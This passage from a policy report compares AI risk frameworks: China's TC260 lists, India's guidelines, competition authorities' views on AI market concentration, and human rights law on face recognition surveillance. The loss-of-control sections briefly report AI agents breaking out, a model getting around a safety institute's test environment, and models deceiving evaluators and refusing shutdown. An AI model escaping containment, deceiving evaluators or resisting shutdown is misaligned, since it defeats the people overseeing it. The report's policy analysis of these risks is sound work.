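The Chinese list is close to the Western ones on weapons. TC260 warned in 2024 that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It put the design of "cyber weapons" in the same entry but ordinary cyberattacks, such as phishing and password cracking, under cyberspace, so an attack on a power grid could go in either place.

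TC260's main remedy is to keep sensitive material on weapons out of the training data. It also wants providers to be able to trace what people ultimately use a system for. Version 2.0 notes that terrorists might acquire weapons knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. Cleaning the training data does not prevent this, because the model finds those documents after training.

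The 2024 framework gives open-weight models little attention beyond warning that flaws in a foundation model pass to whatever others build on it. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. It adds that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", but the countermeasure it proposes is to assess more carefully how flaws spread, which would not stop a criminal. Sheehan and Singer find this response unsatisfying.

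A stronger measure would be awkward for China, whose developers have increasingly promoted open models. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard, gives evidence for and against such models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. According to researchers, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a test environment of the UK AI Security Institute in August.

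### Loss of control

China's framework listed loss of control in its first version, in 2024, two months after NIST had left it out as speculative. The entry describes AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to "seize control from humans". TC260 put this under ethics, beside changing attitudes to employment and fertility. The reference to self-awareness adds little, since an agent can escape its restrictions without being self-aware.

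Version 2.0 deals with the subject more practically. An appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control and says people should keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control". Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes in this version.

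The newest version concentrates on agents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) confirms that it keeps the three groups of risk and adds a framework for managing agents. According to OhmyNews, each agent receives its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person must approve high-risk operations. When an agent is retired, its operator withdraws its credentials and clears any leftover processes. These controls address the agent's surroundings, one of the three conditions for loss of control that Bengio named after the summer's incident. They do less about an agent that has learned to hide its actions, although version 3.0 discusses models that deceived their evaluators and refused to shut down.

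In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry also named "operational loss of control" as a security risk for agents, and required developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. The Standard reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, the head of the research group Concordia AI, says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised".

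### How much the framework counts

Chinese officials and state media present the framework as a contribution to international cooperation. China Daily quoted an expert, Hong, who said that version 2.0 brought China closer to international norms, including those on trustworthy AI. The first two versions both came with an official English translation. But if foreign governments were the main audience, the entries on catastrophic risk might serve mainly as diplomacy.

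Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is aimed mainly at a domestic audience. They point out that TC260 released version 2.0 at a national cybersecurity event, although it could have presented it at a UN meeting a week later. Their stronger evidence is that TC260 published a draft system of supporting standards within four months of releasing version 1.0. They expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. They also judge that Beijing still gives more weight to development than to risk, and that China lags behind the United States in testing frontier models. The framework is therefore more useful as evidence of what regulators may do next than of what companies do now.

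### Foreign monopolies and state surveillance

Chinese statements present concentration mostly as a danger from abroad. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which TC260 says its framework implements, the government objected to technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. Premier Li Qiang said in July 2025 that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026) reports that, after warnings from American researchers in September 2026, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said "no single country or enterprise" could solve the problem alone.

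The framework classifies this concern as a supply-chain risk. TC260 writes that "certain countries" may use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. It lists this risk as inherent in the technology, although export bans are government decisions, and Version 3.0 keeps this classification. According to OhmyNews, Version 3.0's principles for trustworthy AI also include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

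The dependence is real, and the UN's scientific panel has also warned of it. But the 2024 list does not include the risk of a Chinese company dominating its home market. The closest entry, on flaws that spread through reused models, covers a single point of failure but does not address who owns it.

None of the 26 entries covers state surveillance, and neither Sheehan and Singer nor OhmyNews reports such an entry among the later additions. TC260 does warn against collecting data without consent and against classifying people by behaviour or social status in order to discriminate. It also calls for strict measures against systems that study users' questions to profile their "personal mindset". A police force could break all of these rules, but TC260 wrote its guidelines for developers, service providers and users. The list includes government agencies as possible victims, when their staff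 type confidential data into a chatbot.

NIST also left out surveillance, so the omission isn't unique to China. But the category of cognitive risk makes it more serious in China's case. To detect cognitive warfare, the authorities have to monitor what people publish and read, and human rights bodies regard such monitoring as a possible harm in itself.

### India's six classes

India's IT ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, drafted them. The committee advised against a separate AI law for now, and one of its seven principles puts innovation ahead of restraint. The committee distinguishes six kinds of risk.

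| Class | Examples in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Deepfakes, poisoned data or models, inputs designed to mislead a system |
| Bias and discrimination | Decisions based on inaccurate data that cost people work or opportunities |
| Transparency failures | Using personal data to build AI without consent |
| Systemic risks | Disruption of the AI supply chain through market concentration, geopolitical instability or changes in regulation |
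| Loss of control | Systems that escape control and disturb public order or safety |
| National security | Disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, lethal autonomous weapons |

Most of these classes describe how a harm arises, but national security describes what it threatens, so the two kinds overlap. A forged video of a minister counts as malicious use when a blackmailer makes it, but as a national security risk when a foreign state spreads it before an election. India therefore separates individual deception from organised disinformation more clearly than Bengio's team does, and brings organised disinformation closer to China's idea of cognitive warfare. But the committee did not add anything like ideological security.

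The Indian committee uses "systemic risk" to mean a weakness in the supply chain, with market concentration as one of the causes. This differs from the meanings used by Bengio's team and in EU law. If a hospital network runs on a foreign company's model and the company withdraws from India, the guidelines cover the interruption. They contain much less on the price the hospitals paid beforehand or the company's influence over health policy.

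*Astra* (2026), an academic classification of AI risks for India, lists "compute monopolies" among its socioeconomic risks, alongside unemployment and environmental harm. It treats concentrated power as a harm even when supply is not interrupted. According to the paper, such risks need changes in governance, whereas technical changes can often reduce bias or data leaks. It also lists the exclusion of people who speak India's regional languages, which a hospital's software could cause even while running without interruption.

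The case for India's approach is that existing laws on fraud, consumer protection and personal data already cover many of the harms, and that small companies can follow voluntary guidance cheaply. The committee also recommended a national database of AI incidents and a risk assessment method based on evidence of harm in India. These could be used to correct the current list of risks, which consists mostly of examples. However, voluntary commitments do least to restrain the firms that would gain most by ignoring them. The guidelines also have no category for state surveillance. India's data protection law allows the government to exempt its own agencies, which the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, has criticised.

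### The New Delhi summit

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, successor to the Bletchley Park meeting. Around 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. While the Bletchley signatories had concentrated on the dangers of frontier AI, those in New Delhi focused mainly on spreading the benefits of AI, with themes such as skills, science, economic growth and the "democratisation" of AI resources.

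The declaration addresses market concentration from the perspective of those who lack the technology. Its signatories took note of a voluntary charter on widening access to the basic resources for AI and supporting local innovation. India had already begun widening access at home by offering its researchers and start-ups subsidised time on tens of thousands of AI chips.

Supporters can fairly say that this answers the UN advisory body's complaint that the main AI initiatives left out most of the global South. The wide endorsement is some evidence that poorer countries found a reason to take part. But wider access does not necessarily reduce market concentration. A start-up in Chennai that rents subsidised chips still depends on the companies that design them, and when more customers use the same few models, one fault can affect more people. The charter cannot prevent that, and because it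 is voluntary, it gives a country no claim on a supplier that decides to leave.

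## Competition authorities: market concentration as a problem of market power

The voluntary charter from New Delhi does not bind suppliers of AI chips or models, but competition authorities can block a merger, fine a firm or order it to change its contracts. They can do so without a list of AI risks. Being large is not illegal in itself, and the authorities ask whether a firm has enough power over a market to harm its customers or keep rivals out. This is only part of what other bodies mean by concentration.

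### Four meanings of concentration

The OECD's expert group worried about control by a few companies in a few countries, and the 2025 International AI Safety Report covered market concentration and single points of failure in one section. Each grouped together problems that cause harm in different ways.

Market power is a firm's ability to act largely without regard to its competitors, customers and suppliers. A firm with market power can charge more or offer less. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a paper for the OECD's Competition Committee, explains that such a firm can also use its position in one market to win another. For example, a cloud company that rents out computing power and also sells its own AI model could give rival developers fewer chips or make them wait longer. It would lose some rental income at first but face fewer competitors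 afterwards.

Concentration of AI development in a few countries can do harm even when no firm has market power. If ten American companies competed so fiercely that none made much profit, a country without AI developers would still import all its AI. It might gain from cheap tools, but any profits and most of the experience of building models would go elsewhere, and that experience helps the leaders stay ahead.

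Political power is influence over officials rather than customers. A large company can lobby for rules that suit it, and can afford to comply with complicated rules that might put a smaller rival out of business. The UN's scientific panel fears that this could lead to the capture of governments. Companies can have this influence without a monopoly, since ten competing firms can lobby together.

Dependence on one supplier creates a single point of failure, even if the supplier does nothing wrong. Even two AI developers that compete fiercely may have to stop work at the same time if they depend on the same factory and it closes.

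A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another, or make it worse. Splitting the chip designer Nvidia in two would create competition, but both halves would probably still send their designs to the same manufacturer in Taiwan. A government can subsidise a national chipmaker to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers, but Jackson and Hogg warn that public money may entrench companies that are already dominant.

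### UNCTAD's figures

The United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) focuses mainly on the gap between countries. Its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) reports that 100 companies account for more than 40 per cent of the world's business spending on research and development. UN Geneva's article *AI's $4.8 trillion future* (2025) cites this as a sign of concentrated power.

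However, the figure dates from 2022 and covers research of every kind, not AI specifically. Software and computer services made up 24 per cent of the hundred companies' spending, barely more than pharmaceuticals and biotechnology at 23 per cent, and car manufacturers accounted for another 17 per cent. The rise in the software share is more informative, because it was only 9 per cent ten years earlier.

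About half of the hundred companies have their headquarters in the United States and about 13 per cent in China, up from 2 per cent a decade before. None are based in any other developing country. The two countries also produce around a third of scientific articles and two-thirds of patents on "frontier technologies", a group of 17 that includes wind energy and electric cars as well as AI.

UNCTAD also points out that at the end of 2024 Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft were each worth more than $3 trillion, close to Africa's yearly output. It concedes in a footnote that this compares a stock with a flow. A company's market value reflects the profits investors expect over many years, while output is measured over a single year. High expected profits may come from market power or from a good product that is hard to copy.

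The main harm UNCTAD fears is that companies will develop AI more to replace workers than to help them, because their commercial motives do not always match the public interest. Poorer countries would then lose the advantage that low wages give them. Competing companies might well make the same choice as a monopolist, so if UNCTAD is right, competition law alone would not prevent this.

### The warnings of 2024

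The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began studying foundation models in 2023. Its April 2024 update, *AI Foundation Models*, counted more than 330 known models, over 120 of them released since September 2023. The CMA was still worried because Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple were active at several stages of the business, from data and computing power to the phones and office software through which people use AI. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said in a press release that the CMA had gone from being curious to having "real concerns".

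Silicon UK's *UK Regulator Flags Competition Risks Of AI Foundation Models* lists three risks that Cardell described in a speech that month. In July the heads of competition enforcement at the European Commission, the CMA, the US Justice Department and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted much the same list. Vestager, Cardell and colleagues (2024), in *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*, name these risks:

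- Concentrated control of key inputs. Developers need specialised chips, computing power, data and expert staff, so a company that controls a scarce input can influence who builds models and what they build.
- Market power that firms entrench or extend. A company that already dominates phones or online search can put its own AI in front of its users, and so carry its position over into the new market.
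- Arrangements between major firms. An established company can invest in a young rival and gain enough influence to steer it, without buying it outright.

The officials also set out three principles for avoiding these harms: fair dealing, products that work with one another, and real choice for customers. They accused no one of breaking the law and presented no new evidence. They based their concerns on the structure of the market and on their experience with earlier digital markets, where they believe authorities acted too late. They faced their own version of the evidence dilemma and chose to watch closely and warn early.

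Their statement is also a small risk classification. It covers fraud only where firms use AI to deceive consumers, and privacy where firms unfairly train models on people's data. The officials also mention algorithms that let competitors fix prices, a harm that most other schemes do not list. They do not mention misinformation, but they are concerned that writers and publishers may have only a few AI companies to sell to. They think such buyers could harm the free flow of information, which would damage information integrity even if no one published anything false.

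### What FTC staff found in the contracts

Cloud companies have invested large sums in AI developers without taking them over. In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to answer questions about three of these partnerships. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), cites public reports that Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

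FTC staff found that the investor receives a share in the developer and some rights to its revenue, while the developer must spend much of this money on the investor's cloud services. This spending lowers the investor's risk, because if the developer fails, part of the investment has already come back as sales. The developer probably gets cheaper computing power than it could find on its own.

Some contracts also give the cloud company exclusive rights, board seats or a say in decisions. Others let it see the developer's technology, finances and customer use. Since all three cloud companies build AI models themselves, they may learn from a partner how to compete with it. A developer may also find it hard to leave because of its contract and because its software is tuned to the cloud company's chips.

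Staff identified three areas to watch. The partnerships could limit other developers' access to computing power and skilled engineers, make it more expensive for the partners to change supplier, and give cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lack. Staff said this was not a formal legal or economic analysis.

Two FTC commissioners thought the staff should have stopped before that point. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson, supported by Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the findings but dissented from the section on areas to watch, which he called speculation. He argued that a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions about an industry. He also thought AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology companies, in which case heavy regulation could protect them.

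Ferguson is right that three contracts can prove little, and the staff had said much the same. His objection is weaker against the staff's account of the contract terms, which came from company documents. A lawyer can tell from a contract whether a partnership makes it harder for the developer to leave. But whether the public is worse off depends on what the developer would have done without the money, which the staff did not examine.

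Deals have since grown far larger than those in the study. Jackson and Hogg list deals announced over about six weeks in September and October 2025. Oracle agreed to sell OpenAI $300 billion of cloud computing, and Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. The Nvidia deal has the circular pattern that FTC staff described, with a chip supplier instead of a cloud company.

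### Shares along the supply chain

To train a model, a developer rents computing power from a cloud company. One firm designs the chips in the company's data centres, and another makes them using machines from a third. Jackson and Hogg collected estimates of who supplies each stage.

| Stage | Leading suppliers | Reported share of the world market |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML (Netherlands) | Over 80% |
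| Manufacture of advanced AI chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | Over 80% |
| Graphics processors (GPUs) for AI | Nvidia (US) | Over 80% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Over 60% together |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Over 60% together |
| Chip design software | Cadence, Synopsys, Siemens | Over 60% together |

(For the last row, the text of their paper gives Arm in place of Siemens.)

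ASML's position is the strongest because no other company has sold the kind of machine needed to make the newest chips. TSMC's managers have claimed that 99 per cent of the world's AI accelerators, the chips that do the heavy calculation, use TSMC's technology. The other estimates do not contradict this figure.

Jackson and Hogg warn that they did not define any markets, so the shares may not describe markets in the economic sense. Market definition can change the shares substantially. Google, for instance, designs its own AI chips and mostly offers them through its own cloud, so they do not count in a table of GPUs. If customers can easily rent Google's chips instead of Nvidia's, Nvidia's share of the relevant market is below its share of GPUs. Shares also depend on the region. One estimate for 2025 puts Nvidia at 54 per cent of AI accelerators in China and Huawei at 28 per cent.

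A high market share does not prove harm. TSMC, ASML and Nvidia together spent almost $20 billion on research and development in 2024, and companies would have less reason to take such risks if success were not profitable. In some markets, firms compete to become the main supplier for the next decade, and the winner gains a high share. Harm may begin later, when the winner finds it cheaper to keep others out than to keep improving. Newcomers then need a great deal of money and years of preparation. In Nvidia's case, they also face CUDA, its software for programming GPUs. Developers have built so much on CUDA that moving to another firm's chips could mean replacing many of their tools.

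### Why "the top three hold 60 per cent" settles little

Authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100 × 100 = 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal-sized firms scores 100. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so the index can distinguish between markets in which the leading firms have the same combined share.

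| Shares of the largest firms | Sum of their squares | Index for the whole market |
|---|---|---|
| One firm with 80% | 6,400 | 6,400 to 6,800 |
| Three firms with 20% each | 1,200 | 1,200 to 2,000 |
| Three firms with 40%, 15% and 5% | 1,850 | 1,850 to 2,050 |

The last column gives a range because the index depends on the sizes of the firms not listed. It is near the lower figure if those firms are tiny, and reaches the higher one if they are as big as they can be without overtaking the firms listed.

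Under the merger guidelines that the US authorities adopted in December 2023, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 points on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The authorities presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves the market above that level and raises the index by more than 100 points. A market in which one firm holds 80 per cent scores at least 6,400. When three firms hold 60 per cent between them, the score depends on how they divide that share. If they hold equal shares and the other rivals are all small, the market scores about 1,200, but if one of the three holds 40 per cent, it scores more than 1,800.

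The rows marked "over 60%" in the supply-chain table therefore need more detail. SK Hynix reportedly has more than half the market for high-bandwidth memory, and that share alone adds at least 2,500 points to the index. For cloud computing, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data up to April 2026, puts the combined share of the three largest providers at 74 per cent in 2023. They would contribute at least 1,825 points or so, the minimum if their shares were equal. The more exact combined share therefore puts cloud computing over the American line, if the world market is the right one to measure.

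The presumption depends on the rise in the index as well as its level. When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*. If two of the three equal leaders merged, the rise would be 2 × 20 × 20 = 800 points, taking the index from 1,200 to 2,000 and triggering the presumption. If the leader with 40 per cent bought a rival with 1 per cent, the rise would be only 80 points, and there would be no presumption even though the market was already highly concentrated. Buying several such rivals one at a time could remove a good deal of future competition. Authorities call this the problem of "killer acquisitions", in which a large firm buys a promising newcomer to stop it from becoming a threat.

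The index is of little use for assessing deals between companies at different stages of the supply chain. In 2020 Nvidia offered $40 billion for Arm, whose chip designs Nvidia's rivals also use. Since the two companies mostly sold different products, their merger would hardly have changed the index in any market. Authorities feared that Nvidia would restrict its rivals' access to Arm's designs, and the companies abandoned the deal in February 2022. Cloud partnerships raise similar concerns and also leave the index unchanged. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026) reports that officials at the December 2025 meeting observed that conventional indicators may miss how firms compete in fast-moving markets.

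### Cases and decisions

Competition authorities have studied AI markets much more than they have penalised companies in them. As of November 2025, Jackson and Hogg knew of no completed enforcement action directly concerning AI infrastructure, although several authorities were investigating chip designers.

The partnerships have mostly passed review. In July 2024 the CMA (2024) listed three merger cases, covering Microsoft's links with OpenAI and with the developer Inflection, and Amazon's links with Anthropic. Microsoft had hired Inflection's key staff and licensed its technology. The CMA decided that this amounted to a merger but was unlikely to reduce competition substantially, while the German authority found that the deal fell outside its merger rules. In March 2025 the CMA also closed the OpenAI case after concluding that Microsoft had influence over the company but had not taken control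 of it.

The CMA concluded that the Inflection deal was harmless. The German decision and the one on OpenAI depended on whether the law applied, so they do not show whether those deals harmed competition. Several countries have responded to such gaps in the law by letting authorities call in deals below the usual thresholds, which leaves companies less certain about which deals an authority might examine.

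Competition authorities have studied cloud computing most thoroughly. The CMA's market investigation, which ended in July 2025, found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power in the UK and recommended that the authority consider using its new digital markets powers against them. Earlier studies in several countries reported similar obstacles to switching providers, such as fees for moving data out of one company's cloud and licences that make software more expensive to run on a rival's. These obstacles are easier to remove than a lead in chip manufacturing because they mostly come from prices and contract terms.

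In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Meta was shutting rival AI providers out of WhatsApp. The case fits the second risk in the joint statement because it concerns a popular service through which chatbots reach the public.

China's market regulator has reportedly opened a case against Nvidia over its purchase of Mellanox, which makes networking equipment for data centres. The regulator approved the purchase in 2020 on condition that Nvidia supply Chinese customers on fair terms, and it now suspects a breach. The European Commission cleared the deal without conditions. The complaint may be sound, but the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and China has discouraged its own firms from buying Nvidia's, so an outsider can hardly tell how much of the case is competition policy and how much is trade policy.

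The case against Intel suggests how long such disputes can last. In 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion over rebates that it said kept computer makers from buying a rival's processors. The EU's highest court ruled against the Commission on the rebates in 2024 because the Commission had not dealt properly with Intel's economic arguments. By then GPUs had overtaken Intel's processors as the most important chips for AI.

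### Prices, newcomers and changes of leader

The market for models provides the best argument against the authorities' fears. According to the OECD's brief, the number of language model developers rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of available models rose from 22 to 453. The brief's quality-adjusted price index for these models fell by nearly 80 per cent over the same period.

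OECD economists also track the "AI economic frontier". A developer is on it if no competitor offers a better model at the same price. Over three years, the number of developers on the frontier grew from two to eight, and each typically stayed on it for only a few months, which is inconsistent with a secure monopoly. New models displaced those of big technology companies as well as those of specialised firms.

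Open-weight models add to competitive pressure because a customer who dislikes a supplier's prices can download a model and run it elsewhere. They also let new firms build on existing models. They do not always weaken the leading firms, though, because a company may release software openly so that others build around it, then profit from related products.

The price index measures the price per token, the small piece of text that models process. AI agents use far more tokens for each task than chatbots do, so a firm's total bill may rise even as the price per token falls. Low prices can also harm competition. Studies of the cloud market found that large providers' free credits may undercut smaller rivals so far that they cannot compete. The OECD's data do not separate price falls caused by better technology from those caused by investors' willingness to lose money.

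Competition among AI developers also does not necessarily lead to competition among the companies that use AI. The OECD's 2025 paper *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* finds that the effect on these companies is "highly context-dependent" and varies with the industry, the size of the firm and its access to data and other inputs.

### Chips and cloud under the models

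The authorities reply that competing models depend on other markets that have changed much less. The OECD puts Nvidia's share of the GPU market at 90 per cent in 2023, which would give a concentration index of at least 8,100. It adds that the five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and that forecasts for 2026 reach $660 billion. Few newcomers can match that spending, and frontier developers need the computing power it buys. If the owners of that computing power favoured their own models, the number of independent developers could fall quickly.

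This reply is strong, but some of its evidence is old. The market shares for chips and cloud date from 2023, and there have been signs of change since then. OpenAI has agreed to buy chips from AMD, Nvidia's closest rival. Large cloud companies are designing their own chips, and smaller ones have won big orders because demand has exceeded supply. Japan's competition authority expects Nvidia to keep its lead in chips for training models but thinks more competition may develop in chips for running them, which can be simpler. Vertical integration can also help competition, because a company as rich as Google is one of the few that could challenge Nvidia.

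Model developers compete hard for now, and nobody has shown that a chip or cloud supplier has used its position to stop them. The suppliers have the means to do so, and some also have a motive, since they sell models themselves. If an authority waits for proof, independent developers may disappear before it acts, but acting too early may discourage the partnerships that fund them. Watching the terms on which developers get chips seems more useful than counting models, because those terms would probably change before the number of models did.

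Falling prices ease the concern about market power more than they ease the other three. Nearly all leading models still come from the United States or China, however often the leader changes. A developer that sells a cheap model can still lobby. Open-weight models reduce dependence on any one developer, but users still need chips to run them, and TSMC probably made those chips.

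## Human rights bodies: surveillance by states and companies

Human rights bodies have a say in how the police use face recognition software, unlike competition authorities, which can act against a company that monopolises the market for it. The main ones here are the UN Human Rights Office (OHCHR), which reports to the Human Rights Council in Geneva, and the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Both deal with governments that watch their own populations, a subject missing from the lists of NIST, TC260 and India's committee.

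### A system that works as intended

A police force that scans faces in a railway station to find wanted thieves may be obeying the law and using accurate software. This is neither malicious use, since nobody intends harm, nor a malfunction, since the software works as intended. The 2025 edition of Bengio's report put privacy under systemic risks, which fits a little better, but a government can use AI to watch one opposition party without deploying it widely. The OECD's experts could rank surveillance seventh without deciding what kind of risk it is.

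Classifying surveillance as misuse whenever the government has bad motives would still leave the railway station without a category, and governments seldom admit to bad motives. The definition does fit Pegasus, a spyware program that gives its operator full access to a phone. According to OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2022), journalists who examined a leaked list of over 50,000 phone numbers found that the targets included at least 189 journalists and 85 human rights defenders.

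In *Policing FRT* (2026), INCLO, a network of civil liberties organisations, argues that even if police face recognition were right every time, the risks to people's rights would multiply, because nobody could be anonymous in public. Making the software more accurate may therefore increase the harm rather than reduce it.

### Interference and justification

Human rights lawyers begin with the right affected. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, protects privacy, and recording and analysing people's faces without their consent interferes with it even if they suffer no other harm. The government must then show that the interference meets four conditions:

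- Legality: a clear, public law authorises the measure and limits it.
- Legitimate aim: the purpose is one that human rights law accepts, such as protecting lives. Tracking dissidents is not.
- Necessity: the measure actually serves that purpose, and no less intrusive one would do.
- Proportionality: the benefit outweighs the harm to people's rights.

The measure must also not discriminate. OHCHR's *El derecho a la privacidad en la era digital* (2025), the Spanish text of a later report, restates this test.

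According to OHCHR, people in a street used to have some protection from surveillance, even though anyone could see them, because watching them took so much work. Now a single officer can monitor dozens of people's social media accounts, and a small team with the right software can profile thousands. The European Court of Human Rights has also held that privacy can cover publicly visible information, especially when someone records it systematically.

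Under this approach, the same camera may be lawful at one place and time and unlawful at another, so there is no list of dangerous technologies. The approach also puts the burden of proof on the government. In the evidence dilemma, officials must decide whether they know enough to restrict a company's product. In state surveillance, officials are the source of the risk, and uncertainty about whether a system works counts against using it.

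The test fits companies less well, because human rights treaties bind states. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies are expected to respect rights, but the principles are not a binding treaty. State and company surveillance also overlap. OHCHR warns that governments get around limits on what they may collect themselves by buying personal data from brokers. Its example is Clearview AI, a company that built a face recognition tool by copying billions of photographs from the internet. Thousands of law enforcement agencies have used the tool, and several data protection authorities have fined the company or ordered it to delete data. OHCHR acknowledges that human rights forums need to give far more attention to how advertisers, banks and data brokers track internet users.

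### Live face recognition at a protest

In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people plan to march against the closure of a hospital. The police expect trouble and want cameras at the entrance to the square to compare every arriving face with a watch list of 200 people.

The interference is easy to establish because the system must process the face of everyone who walks past to find the few on the list. OHCHR describes this as interference "on a mass and indiscriminate scale".

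Legality depends on whether a law specifies who may go on the list, where the police may put the cameras and how long they may keep the images. A general power to keep order would probably not be enough.

The aim is legitimate if the 200 people are wanted for violence, but not if they organised earlier marches. OHCHR says that governments have used biometric systems to identify and track peaceful protesters, and classes this as discrimination based on political opinion.

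Judging necessity requires some numbers. Suppose that ten people on the list turn up in a crowd of about 10,000, and the system recognises nine of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It would produce about ten false alerts, so slightly more than half of the people officers stop would be innocent. The police would also have to explain why officers who know the ten by sight could not find them instead.

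Proportionality is the hardest condition to meet, because the harm goes beyond false alerts. Some people will stay away from a march if they know that the police can identify everyone there. OHCHR concludes that general monitoring of public spaces is "almost invariably disproportionate" and that measures should be limited to a specific threat, place and time. It calls for a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces, at least until safeguards are in place. After that, it would accept such systems only against serious crime or serious threats to public safety, with independent authorisation and audits, and if discriminatory effects can be excluded. Routinely scanning every march would be disproportionate, though using cameras at one entrance for one hour, after credible evidence of a planned attack, might be acceptable.

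Courts have reached different conclusions on this last step. *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, concerned a man who had travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed activist. The police traced and arrested him within days, apparently with the help of face recognition. The court ruled that Russia had violated his privacy and freedom of expression, since his protest had been peaceful and endangered nobody.

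In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal in London heard the case of a campaigner whose face South Wales Police had probably scanned twice with facial recognition cameras, once at a protest outside a defence exhibition. It ruled that the force had acted unlawfully, partly because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. But it did not find the scanning disproportionate, reasoning that the effect on him was negligible and that negligible effects on many other people do not add up to a serious one.

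OHCHR disagrees with the court mainly on this point, because it treats the number of people scanned as central. The judges are right that many trivial intrusions need not add up to a grave one. But the fear of being identified is a collective harm, which can shrink a demonstration even if no single participant loses much. OHCHR has the better argument here, although the court's first finding may matter more in practice, because clear rules about lists and places would prevent many of the worst uses.

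### The AI Act's bans and exceptions

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited the police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. The police may use it to search for missing people and for particular victims of crimes such as abduction or trafficking. They may use it against a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

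Each use needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, except in urgent cases, when the police must apply within 24 hours. National law must also allow such uses, so a member state can keep a complete ban. At the march, a watch list of former organisers or of people suspected of painting slogans would not qualify, but a list of suspects in listed violent crimes could.

Article 5 also bans the untargeted copying of facial images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases, as Clearview did. It bans systems that use a person's biometric data to infer political opinions, race or religion, but police who identify a marcher can learn his opinions from his presence at the march, without inferring them from his face.

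The biggest gap in the ban is that it covers only real-time identification, so it doesn't apply if the police film the march and search the recording the following week. The Act treats this later search as high-risk and requires authorisation and other safeguards. OHCHR thinks that identifying people afterwards can be just as intrusive unless officials show the utmost restraint. The prospect of being identified a week later would deter protesters almost as much as being identified that day.

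### Evidence on the spread of surveillance

OHCHR relies mostly on journalism, market research and submissions from campaign groups. It selected the figures in the table, which are now several years old.

| Finding | Period | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| More than a billion surveillance cameras worldwide | Forecast for 2021 | Includes cameras without AI |
| From about 39 to over 115 cameras per 1,000 people in the ten most heavily watched cities | Around 2022 | The cited sources include a company that sells privacy software |
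| Share of network cameras sold with built-in video analysis rose from under 2% to over 40% | 2010 to 2016 | The analysis need not involve faces |
| At least 65 governments had acquired commercial spyware | 2021 | Spyware need not use AI |

These figures show that the equipment for mass surveillance is widespread, but not how many governments run face recognition on it or how often.

The evidence on benefits is better suited to the test of necessity. Most studies find that cameras reduce some property and vehicle crime modestly at most, and do not seem to affect violent crime. OHCHR also writes that a gunshot detection system was wrong in 89 per cent of cases, which seems too strong. An inquiry by Chicago's inspector general, one of the two sources it cites, found that alerts rarely led to evidence of a gun crime. A real shot can leave no evidence, so the true error rate may well be lower.

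OHCHR relies on surveys as evidence that surveillance harms free expression. In one from 2015, a quarter of the participants who knew about Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance said they had changed how they used some technology. In another, between 34 and 61 per cent of writers, depending on the country, said they had avoided certain topics or considered doing so for fear of government surveillance. Both surveys depend on self-reports, and the second includes writers who only considered avoiding a topic. Still, their results point in the same direction, and self-censorship is hard to measure directly because unwritten articles cannot be counted.

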